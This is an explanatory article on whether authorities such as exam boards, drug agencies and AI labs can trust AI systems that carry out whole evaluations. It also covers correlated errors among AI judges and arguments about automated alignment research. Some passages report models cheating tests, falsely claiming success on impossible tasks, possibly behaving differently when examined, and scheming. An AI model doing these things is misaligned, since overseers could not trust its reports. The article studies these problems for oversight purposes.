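# AI systems that carry out whole evaluations, and whether the responsible authority can trust the result

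## What it means for an AI to carry out a whole evaluation

An evaluation, or assessment, is a process that gathers evidence about something, applies criteria to it and issues a finding. An examiner marking a script, a panel of doctors weighing fifty studies of a treatment and a drug agency reading a company's trial data are all carrying out evaluations. Computers have helped with parts of this work for decades. A single AI system built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) can now collect the evidence, apply the criteria and write the finding, whether it is evaluating an exam script, a body of medical research, a drug application or another AI model.

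The responsible authority is the body that issues the finding or acts on it, such as an exam board, a drug agency or the leadership of an AI laboratory. It still has to answer for the result when an AI did the work, so it needs grounds for relying on something that none of its own people did. How often the AI is right and how the authority could know this are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. An AI might be right almost every time while the authority has no good evidence of it, or the authority might have plenty of favourable statistics about a system that fails on the cases it now has to evaluate.

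### The steps of an evaluation

In *The Nature of Evaluation Part I*, Scriven (1999) describes evaluation as a discipline with its own logic. An evaluator needs factual premises about what the thing is like and how it performs, and value premises about what counts as good. Value premises come from sources such as law, professional standards and studies of what people need. Evaluating a complex object may require several hundred premises of both kinds, and the evaluator must combine them into one overall conclusion. Scriven calls this synthesis and considers it very different from simple deduction or statistical inference.

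Shorter schemes exist for practical use. BetterEvaluation's *The application of the logic of evaluation to the real world* has four steps: define the criteria, set standards of performance, measure the actual performance, and synthesise. King's *Criteria and standards* adds a step that matters a good deal for AI, settling in advance what evidence will be credible, and ends with presenting an answer. The decision that somebody then takes brings the total to six steps. The table shows them for an exam script and a drug application. The exam example follows Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual (England's qualifications regulator), and the drug example follows *Step 4*, the US Food and Drug Administration's public account of its reviews.

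| Step | Exam script | Drug application |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question and criteria | Examiners write the paper and the mark scheme | The agency asks whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use |
| Gather evidence | The candidate writes answers, and the board scans them | The company submits its data, and inspectors visit study sites |
| Apply the criteria | A marker awards marks for each answer | Each specialist reviews one section |
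| Combine the results | The board adds up the marks | The team weighs benefits against known risks |
| Report | The total goes on the record | The project manager assembles the reviews into an "action package" |
| Decide | The board issues a grade | A senior official approves the drug or declines to |

In exams, the work of applying the criteria varies widely. If the answer to a chemistry question is "oxygen", the examiners exercised most of their judgement earlier, when they wrote the question and decided whether a misspelling or the chemical symbol would earn the mark. A program with a fixed rule can do the rest. For an essay worth 40 marks, the marker has to find the description of performance that fits the essay best and then pick a mark within that level, so the judgement happens during marking. An AI can produce a mark in both cases, but Williamson points out that giving a language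 model a mark scheme does not build the scheme into the model, so nobody can assume that its marks come from the criteria.

Besides marking, automation can include writing questions and assembling tests, both of which *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, covers. Even a minor automated step can make a result wrong. Most exam scripts in England are handwritten, so software would first have to transcribe them. Williamson notes that transcription tools based on language models may substitute a common word for the one on the page, and may "correct" what looks like a mistake. A candidate who wrote "oxigen" could then get a mark she should not have under the mark scheme, because the software corrected her spelling before any marker, human or AI, saw the answer.

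A drug application takes longer. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is fit for review. Then a team of doctors, chemists, statisticians, microbiologists, pharmacologists and others spends 6 to 10 months on it. Much of their work is reading, analysis and writing. The medical officer, for instance, has to describe and analyse controlled and uncontrolled studies, according to FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*. An AI could do a good part of this work.

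Other parts are harder to hand over to an AI. Inspectors travel to trial sites and compare the forms that investigators sent to the company with medical records and laboratory results, looking for data that someone invented, altered or withheld. An AI that reads only the submission has only the company's account. Weighing the results also requires a value judgement, because every drug has side effects and the FDA considers a drug "safe" when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. An AI that combines the results makes that trade-off, even if nobody has told it how. In December 2025 the FDA listed pre-market reviews, review validation and inspections among the tasks in which AI agents would assist its staff. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*, the agency also told the news outlet Stat that the agents will not make regulatory decisions.

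An AI carries out a whole evaluation when it gathers or selects the evidence, applies the criteria, combines the results and writes the report. Normally, people still choose the question beforehand, and someone other than the AI makes the decision afterwards.

### Four arrangements

Test publishers have considered how to combine human and machine work for longer than most. The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers list five ways to do it, from automated marking that nobody reviews to marking by people alone. Most uses of AI outside exams also fall under one of four arrangements.

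In the most modest arrangement, the AI does one step, such as transcribing the handwriting or picking out scripts that look unusual, and people do the others. An error in that step can still affect later ones, as with the corrected spelling, but human assessors make the judgement.

An AI can also check human assessors. The AI and a human marker each mark every script, and if their marks differ by more than a certain amount, the script goes to a reviewer. The human marker does not see the AI's mark, so it cannot influence her. Ofqual particularly supports work on AI for this kind of quality assurance. The difference alone does not show which mark is wrong, so the reviewer must be able to weigh both.

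In the third arrangement, the AI is the primary assessor. It produces the finding, and people check some or all of its output. Williamson discusses several versions, each with a drawback. If people review every mark, the board saves no effort, and the reviewers may drift towards the AI's mark. If they review a sample and find a bad mark that nobody can explain, the board may have to re-mark everything. If the AI passes difficult scripts to human markers, candidates in the same exam are in practice marked against slightly different criteria.

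Finally, an AI may be the sole assessor. Its finding stands unless someone overturns it, and no human makes the same judgement independently. Ofqual's rules do not permit this for a student's mark. In the testing literature that Williamson surveys, researchers agree that an automated mark used alone needs more and better evidence behind it than one used to check a human marker.

An AI can be the sole assessor even when a person signs off on the result. Williamson cites legal research that treats the AI as the decision-maker whenever a person puts its output into effect automatically, for example because an employer has told them to. If a reviewer approves every mark without reading it, the AI alone has assessed those scripts, however the procedure manual describes the process.

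### Who decides, and who answers for the decision

The international standards bodies' vocabulary for certification separates producing a finding from deciding on it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) has separate entries for review (considering whether the evidence and the way people obtained it were adequate), decision (concluding from that review whether the object meets the requirements) and attestation (issuing a statement to that effect). An earlier standard, for bodies that certify products, uses "evaluation" only for selecting evidence and determining what it shows, so the evaluator's work ends before anyone decides. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces that definition in its glossary entry *Evaluation*.

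The FDA works much like this. Reviewers write evaluations with recommendations, team leaders and directors consider them, a senior official decides, and a company that disagrees can appeal. In exams, evaluating and deciding are less separate. Boards have a short period for marking and cannot mark every script twice, so a second marker is unlikely to see a script unless the board selects it for a quality check or someone queries the result. A human marker is therefore already quite close to being a sole assessor. The board's grounds for trusting her marks are her training, a standardisation exercise that brings her into line with the principal examiner, and sometimes statistical monitoring while she works. It would also need grounds for trusting the marks of an AI in her place.

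The responsible authority differs from field to field. In English education it is the exam board, supervised by Ofqual, and for drugs it is the agency. In medicine it depends on the finding. A clinician or hospital is responsible for acting on a diagnosis, while the body that publishes a treatment guideline is responsible for the review of studies behind it. In AI development, the company that built a model generally decides whether to release it, and its leadership is responsible for the safety tests behind that decision.

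ISO/IEC's terms show a weakness in this last case. They call an assessment "first-party" if the provider of the object performs it, even if an outside contractor does the work under the provider's control. An AI auditor that a laboratory runs on its own model is therefore also first-party. A second party has an interest in the object as a user or on users' behalf, and the examples include regulators. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

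### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on a finding without redoing the work behind it, as people do with thermometers and railway timetables. Trusting a person means relying on them and also expecting that they understand what is at stake, intend to do the job properly and will account for it if it goes wrong.

A board that employs an experienced examiner has figures for how closely her marks match the principal examiner's. It also knows that she can understand the sentences she reads, which Williamson describes as a fall-back for all human marking, good or bad. And it can ask her why she gave a mark, retrain her or stop employing her.

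Little of this carries over to an AI. Williamson argues that no current system exercises academic judgement, and warns that describing AI in human terms may lead people to trust its output too much. Others dispute what language models understand, but an authority can treat the AI as an instrument and ask for evidence of how it performs without settling that argument. A language model is an awkward instrument, though, because it may give different outputs for the same script, its provider may change it without notice, and its reported confidence may not match its accuracy. A single calibration, which might be enough for a thermometer, is therefore weak evidence of how accurate next month's marks will be.

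### Five questions for the authority

An authority that wants to rely on an AI's findings has to evaluate the AI's evaluation, which Scriven calls meta-evaluation. The authority should be able to answer five questions. These are only a way to organize the evidence and do not come from a regulator or standard.

1. Is the AI accurate by a sound standard? Testers compare its findings with a reference standard, meaning the answers they treat as correct. For "oxygen" there is a right answer. For a long essay there may be a range of legitimate marks, and the comparison then measures agreement with a senior examiner, who may be mistaken. If the evidence for the human marking is weak, close agreement with it cannot prove much.

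2. Does that accuracy hold for the present cases? English exam boards write new papers for each session and almost never try the questions out beforehand, so any earlier test of the AI used different questions. The difference may matter. Williamson cites studies in which a change as slight as a synonym affected how models performed.

3. Is the assessor free of influence from what it assesses? Candidates can learn to write for the machine. An AI also has to read the material it judges, and whoever wrote that material had a chance to put something in it for the AI's benefit. If the object is another AI model, it might behave differently under examination.

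4. Would human review catch the errors that remain? Checking is a different task from doing the work, and people may be worse at it, particularly when most of what they check is right and the procedure lets them skip the thinking that the original task required.

5. Can someone explain, correct and answer for the result? A candidate who disputes a grade needs a reason and a remedy. Even the designers of a large neural network cannot readily say why a given script led to a given mark, and the explanations that other software generates afterwards can mislead.

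Even an excellent accuracy figure would not show that a tired reviewer can spot the remaining mistakes, or that a board could find and correct every result that a faulty update had spoiled.

### Why the matter is pressing now

Automated essay scoring is decades old, and two large tests, the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language, use it routinely. The essays studied in this research are mostly short, about 300 words, and the software scores the quality of the writing more than the content. Classical systems predict a human marker's score from features that their designers choose, such as the essay's length or range of vocabulary. Experts can trace how such a system arrived at a score, and the same essay gets the same score every time.

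Later systems lack some of these properties. Deep neural networks learn their own features from scripts that people have marked, and experts can no longer trace how the network gets from a script to a mark. A general language model can mark without any such training, from a mark scheme and perhaps a few examples. One model might therefore mark many exams, which is a large part of its appeal. But the board no longer controls what the model learned from, and often cannot find out.

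The general agent, a more recent development, is an AI system that plans and carries out a long series of actions, such as searching, running code and writing up the results, without a person directing each one. METR, a research organisation that measures how AI agents cope with long tasks, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of tasks. The figure refers to the time a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and an exam board would be unlikely to accept an assessor that succeeds half the time. Still, many evaluations would take a person less than two working days. Anthropic already uses agents to help audit its own models, though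 a person must read the transcripts that one of them collects.

In research, agents now attempt whole projects, from choosing the problem to writing the manuscript, but the means of checking their work have not kept pace. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these agents with the "Robot Scientist" machines of the 2000s, which logged their hypotheses in a form that others could audit. It also examines what the makers of 24 autonomous research systems had released. The code was public for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small and comes mostly from computing research, where code and runs are easier to inspect than in most fields.

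## Arguments for and against relying on an assessor that cannot be fully checked

People often rely on findings they could not check themselves. A patient takes a drug because a doctor prescribed it, and a jury accepts a pathologist's account of a death. If it can be reasonable to rely on an expert whose work one cannot follow, it may also be reasonable to rely on an AI. This comparison is the starting point of the case for reliance, much of which philosophers had worked out before large language models existed.

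### Choosing an expert without being one

The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagreed, arguing that she may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's are good. She can use five kinds of evidence: the arguments that rival experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of expertise such as credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was considering a novice choosing between two people who contradict each other. An exam board choosing between an AI's mark and an examiner's is in much the same position, although it employs experts and so is better placed to judge than his novice.

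A novice usually can't learn directly from an expert's argument, because she can't judge its premises or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that she can use arguments indirectly, by inferring that an expert who answers every objection knows more than one who keeps running out of replies. He warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because a coached witness has both. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert unless the expert is also a skilled debater. A language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong finding as easily as for a right one, so an authority learns little from how well it argues. Its argument is more useful when it cites something a person can look up, such as a line in the candidate's script.

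With agreement, what matters is whether the experts could have disagreed. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim H. Their agreement supports H to the extent that it is likelier if H is true than if H is false, and this ratio is the product of two factors (the bar means "given that"):

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

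× P(Y believes H | X does, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does, and H is false)

The evidence Y adds by agreeing with X depends on how likely Y is to agree when X is right, divided by how likely Y is to agree when X is wrong. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever his guru X believes, that ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true of a disciple who follows X only 40% of the time, if he is no more likely to follow when X is right. Y's opinion counts only if Y might have noticed a mistake that X missed, either by working separately or by checking X's reasons critically.

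A second run of the same model may catch a random slip, but it is unlikely to correct an error the model makes every time. A model from another company might do better. Levy objects that judging whether experts are independent itself takes expertise, since scientists in every field rely on one another in ways that outsiders cannot assess. Independence is easier to check in AI models than in scientists, because testers can give two models thousands of questions with known answers and count the mistakes they share.

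Credentials are better evidence of competence in people than in AI systems. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement by established experts, who have tested the holder and approved of what she knows. Someone with a medical degree can usually also notice that a page is missing from a chart, though no examiner tested her on it. An AI system that passes the same examination may lack abilities that nobody thought to test.

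An assessor may have an interest in the result. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38% of those sponsored by non-profits. An AI has no salary or career, which is an advantage over a paid expert witness. But the company that sells it has an interest in the result, and so does a laboratory that uses its own AI to audit its own model. An AI can also have a bias that serves nobody's interests, and asking who paid for the work will not reveal it.

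Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things shows that she knows something, even to people who don't understand her methods. An AI can build a track record in the same way when the answer eventually becomes known or a machine can check it. Ding and colleagues note that the clearest successes of AI in research pair a model with an automatic checker, such as software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. They contrast these successes with ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed results when it judged its own work.

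Nothing that happens later will show that an essay deserved 31 marks out of 40, so the AI's record consists of its agreement with examiners. Levy's main conclusion is that people can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. An exam board that trusts its principal examiner can therefore extend this trust to an AI that marks as she does. But if nobody's judgement on a question deserves much trust, the authority cannot justify trusting an AI in this way.

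### Justified belief without understanding

Another argument for reliance comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Goldman also helped to develop. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, and the drinker does not need to know how the machine works.

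Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A simulation is opaque to a person if she cannot get at and survey all the steps that justify its output, and for most simulations in science no human could. Scientists may still believe the output, Durán and Formanek argue, if the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of evidence that it is:

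- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements of the real world
- robustness analysis, which means seeing whether differently built models give the same result, as researchers did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak evidence on its own.

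Standard reliabilism requires only that the process be reliable, not that anyone know it is. This would hardly be enough for an authority that must answer to others. Durán and Formanek also require justification for the methods used to show that a simulation is reliable. For example, if a simulation starts from random numbers and the generator that produces them isn't really random, researchers cannot trust the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

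The four sources do not apply equally well to a language model. Validation is possible where there is a good reference standard. Verification is much harder, because there are no equations for essay marking that the network is supposed to solve. Robustness analysis requires models that differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence, the same condition Goldman set for experts. The history of use is short and starts again, at least in part, with each new model.

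Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and warns that reliability requires more than accuracy. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". By Durán's account it was right about 95% of the time. When the researchers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had picked up some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that the researchers were justified in believing that a person was a criminal because of his face, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network had no access to. He therefore also asks whether developers have built sound domain knowledge into a system, and whether other researchers have debated and replicated its results. Reliability can also vary by place.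 IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local clinicians thought best.

### Accuracy or reasons

Many people would say that a candidate who fails an exam, or a patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment, is owed reasons as well as a correct decision. A scientist who uses an opaque simulation to study galaxies has no such obligation, because the results are not decisions about people. Reliabilism is a theory of when a belief is justified, so it does not address whether people are owed reasons for a decision.

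Suppose an exam board has 100,000 scripts and a choice of two assessors. The first gives the right grade 99% of the time but cannot explain its grades. The second is right 95% of the time and gives its true reasons for every grade. The first will get 1,000 grades wrong and the second 5,000. Candidates could use the second assessor's reasons to challenge their grades, but the board would have to correct more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors for the second assessor to leave fewer wrong grades, even if the board corrected none of the first's errors. That is unlikely, because candidates whose grades are too high will not complain. If they account for half the errors, appeals can correct at most 2,500.

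If all that matters is getting grades right, the board should choose the opaque assessor. There are still arguments for an assessor that gives reasons. Some people may hold that an explanation is part of fair treatment, so a candidate who gets the right grade without one has lost something. Reasons can also reveal a pattern in the errors. If the 1,000 errors fell mainly on candidates with an unusual style of writing, a board without reasons to read might not notice unless it compared the assessor's grades with human marks for different groups of candidates.

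Lastly, the example assumes that the assessors are right 99% and 95% of the time, but a real board would have to establish this from a sample of checked scripts and then assume that the next exam is similar. If an assessor gives reasons, an examiner can also use them to check an individual grade against the script. This works only if the stated reasons produced the grade, which is doubtful when a language model writes them.

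Whether to rely on an opaque assessor that is 99% accurate depends on what the finding is for. A laboratory screening chemicals for further tests should use it, because nobody is owed an explanation of the result. In a criminal trial, few people would accept an unexplained conviction, even at that accuracy. An exam board could use the opaque assessor and have an examiner re-mark any script on appeal, with reasons. Candidates who appealed would then get an explanation of their final grade, but not of their original one.

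### The case against reliance

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument against relying on such an assessor. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a proposal to have AI agents do more and more alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help establish that the next is safe. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, and that a developer could release a dangerous system because of it.

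This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The estimated risk must be low, and the estimate must also be calibrated, so that among systems rated 99% likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 are.

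Crisp tasks have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even if they cannot specify how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travels through an invisible "aether". Marking essays is a fuzzy task, and it would also be hard to supervise if, for instance, examiners as a group tended to overrate long essays.

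Two tasks central to a safety assessment are hard to supervise. The first is judging what test results imply about the real system. Developers cannot put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. The second is combining many findings that may share the same weaknesses. If developers train agents on flawed human judgements of such work, the agents will learn to make errors, and people with the same flawed judgement will then review the agents' work.

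People make errors in research too, so the argument holds only if there is reason to expect AI errors to be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot.

1. *Optimisation pressure.* Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones judges tend to miss.
2. *Alien mistakes.* Agents may make errors that no human would make and no reviewer thinks to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
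3. *Correlated research.* Agents that share weights (the numbers a network learns in training), data and training methods may make the same error in many studies at once.
4. *Volume.* Agents can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under time pressure and makes connections between studies harder to see.
5. *Arguments beyond human evaluation.* A solution for a very advanced AI may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

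Suppose, as a hypothetical example of how optimisation pressure might work, that an agent makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle errors, of which they catch 10%. They find 100 errors and miss 100. The developer then trains the agent until it no longer makes the errors that reviewers caught, which leaves 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. On the next round of similar work, reviewers catch 9 of each kind and miss 82. The errors they find have fallen by 82% but the errors they miss have fallen by only 18%, so the work has improved by much less than the review suggests.

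The other reasons vary in strength. Mistakes unlike a human's could also be easier to notice because they look absurd, and a reviewer who had seen one revealing file name would look for others. Researchers can measure correlation today, while arguments that humans cannot evaluate are a worry about future systems.

The final premise is that researchers cannot wait for real-world failures to reveal mistakes in alignment research, because such a failure might be catastrophic. Agents would therefore have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

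Bowkis and colleagues do not assume that the AI means to deceive anyone, so even excellent evidence of an AI assessor's good intentions would not answer their argument. They set aside deliberate sabotage, as well as the case in which nobody finds a way to make the next system safe and the developers know it.

Most of this is argument, with some supporting observations. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. The figures show that models produce misleading work when they cannot complete a task. Experiments on reviewers are needed to find out whether they miss more misleading work from models than from humans.

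### Ten findings and one mistake

A numerical example shows the problem of combining findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose that an authority starts with even odds that a system is safe, and that each of the ten findings is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the findings are independent, the authority multiplies the odds by three ten times, which gives odds of 59,049 to 1 that the system is safe.

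Now suppose that all ten findings depend on the same assumption about how such systems work, and that if one is misleading, they all are. Together they then provide only as much evidence as one finding, so the odds are 3 to 1.

Real evidence will usually lie in between, and a small chance of a shared mistake is enough to remove most of the confidence. Suppose each finding is favourable 90% of the time if the system is safe and 30% of the time if it is unsafe, which keeps the ratio at three. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw in the method makes all ten findings favourable whether or not the system is safe. Ten favourable findings then give odds of about 35 to 1.

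| How the ten findings are related | Odds that the system is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| Independent, except for a 1% chance of a common flaw | about 35 to 1 | about 3% |
| Two groups of five, each resting on one assumption | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| All resting on one assumption | 3 to 1 | 25% |

If there is a 1% chance that the findings all share a flaw, another hundred findings of the same kind would hardly reduce the authority's doubt. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about that flaw, so the authority would do better to test the method. A reviewer might read each of the ten papers and find no error, because each may state its own uncertainty correctly and the mistake is in treating the papers as independent.

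An authority might ask an agent to pick out the few most important studies, because a small number would be easier to combine. Bowkis and colleagues object that the authority would then be relying on the agent's judgement of which studies matter.

### How far language models err together

If an authority uses one model to check another, the check is less useful the more errors the two models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement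 above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would fall for them too. It is more worrying that models with higher accuracy made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues also used AI models to judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong.

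Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this bias in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured similarity as the agreement between two models beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. Nine judges assessed 39 models on questions that the judges had to answer from their own knowledge. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher the judge scored it. After the researchers adjusted for the models' actual accuracy, similarity and score were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

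A panel of AI judges may add little assurance if its members tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). On the main set of questions *r* was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At the same average correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

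The panel was right on 72.0% of these questions and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine members were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, so an authority that treated nine matching verdicts as near-certain would be wrong about one time in eleven.

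Kohli counts an answer as an error when it departs from the human majority, but people disagreed a good deal on some of the questions. On those, the models may share a defensible reading that most people rejected. Kohli partly allowed for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed, and with three groups this accounted for only 7% of the shortfall. The finding also fits older evidence from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, in which 37 models took a test of more than 12,000 questions and all failed the same 160.

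*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that every model gave the same wrong answer to one of those questions, though the question had nine wrong options.

Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring this across all cases in which at least one model is wrong. If two models each fail on 10 questions out of 100 and fail together on only 2, with the same answer both times, they agree 100% of the time by Kim and colleagues' measure and 2 times out of 18, or 11%, by the newer one. The newer measure is more useful to an authority that wants to know how often a second model would fail to flag the first one's mistake.

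### How far the replies go

Human assessors share biases too. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from psychological evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains systematic errors. An authority should therefore compare an AI with the people who would otherwise do the work, rather than reject it merely because it is biased. But people seem to err together less than models do. Kohli reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the three main sets of questions, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. A model's bias can also affect more candidates, because a harsh model affects every script in every exam that uses it, rather than only the scripts one examiner marks.

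Another reply is that science has always made mistakes and corrected them. Physicists gave up the aether, for example, after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repetition corrects many errors of judgement, and that it works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. This reply is strong where failure does little harm and somebody will notice it. If an AI recommends a chemical that turns out not to work in the laboratory, the chemist loses an afternoon and the developers learn something. A wrong exam grade does far less harm than a catastrophe, but it may never be noticed, so the exam board has to look for errors by re-marking scripts. The reply fails for the release of a dangerous AI, because the authority might learn of its mistake only after the AI had caused harm.

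Using varied models helps, though less than one might expect. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers gained more when the two models differed more. Buying from several companies does not guarantee such differences, but models from the same company do agree somewhat more often on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that the increase was about 7 percentage points in the larger of the two leaderboards they studied and about 2 in the other. Most of the agreement would remain after a change of supplier. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the models' votes, some with access to the correct answers, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. An authority should choose a second model for its record of catching the first one's mistakes, regardless of which company supplies it.

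In AI debate, two agents argue opposite sides before a human judge. The judge may be able to settle the matter by examining only the step that decides it, which could make a long argument much easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues see two limits. First, the decisive step may itself require a difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to the system in question. Second, standard debate breaks a claim down into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. They still think breaking a task down is useful if people can judge the parts better than the whole. Nobody yet knows how often this is true of alignment research.

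The remaining hope is that an AI trained on tasks people can check will generalise well to tasks they can't. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will become good at predicting the results of bad tests. The developer cannot discover this by grading the agent's experiments, because it has no reliable way to grade them, which is why it trained the agent on prediction instead.

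Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on problems that have known answers but seem unanswerable to the agent or the reviewer. Researchers could use projects that finished after the agent's training data ends, so that they know the outcome but the agent doesn't. They could also use tasks that only specialists find easy to judge, and see whether non-specialists reach the right verdict with the agent's help. Tests of auditing agents on models with planted faults follow a similar idea. All of these would give an AI the kind of track record that Goldman recommends, but the authority would still have to judge whether its own question is similar enough to the test questions for the record to count.

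## How much human checking supports how much confidence

If people can judge the AI's output, an authority can build a track record for the AI by having them check a random sample of the authority's own cases. Most of the statistical methods for this predate language models and come from fields such as medical screening and quality control. Any number below without a named source is invented for illustration.

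### What an accuracy figure can hide

Suppose an AI marks exam scripts as pass or fail. Its sensitivity is the percentage of deserving scripts that it passes, and its specificity is the percentage of undeserving scripts that it fails. Raw agreement with human markers is an average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of script is. If 98% of scripts deserve a pass, an AI that passes every script agrees with the markers 98% of the time, even though its specificity is zero.

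Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found something close to this in real models. They had 14 language models judge feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything (92.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected more valid feedback than any other model.

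Cohen's kappa is a common way to allow for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

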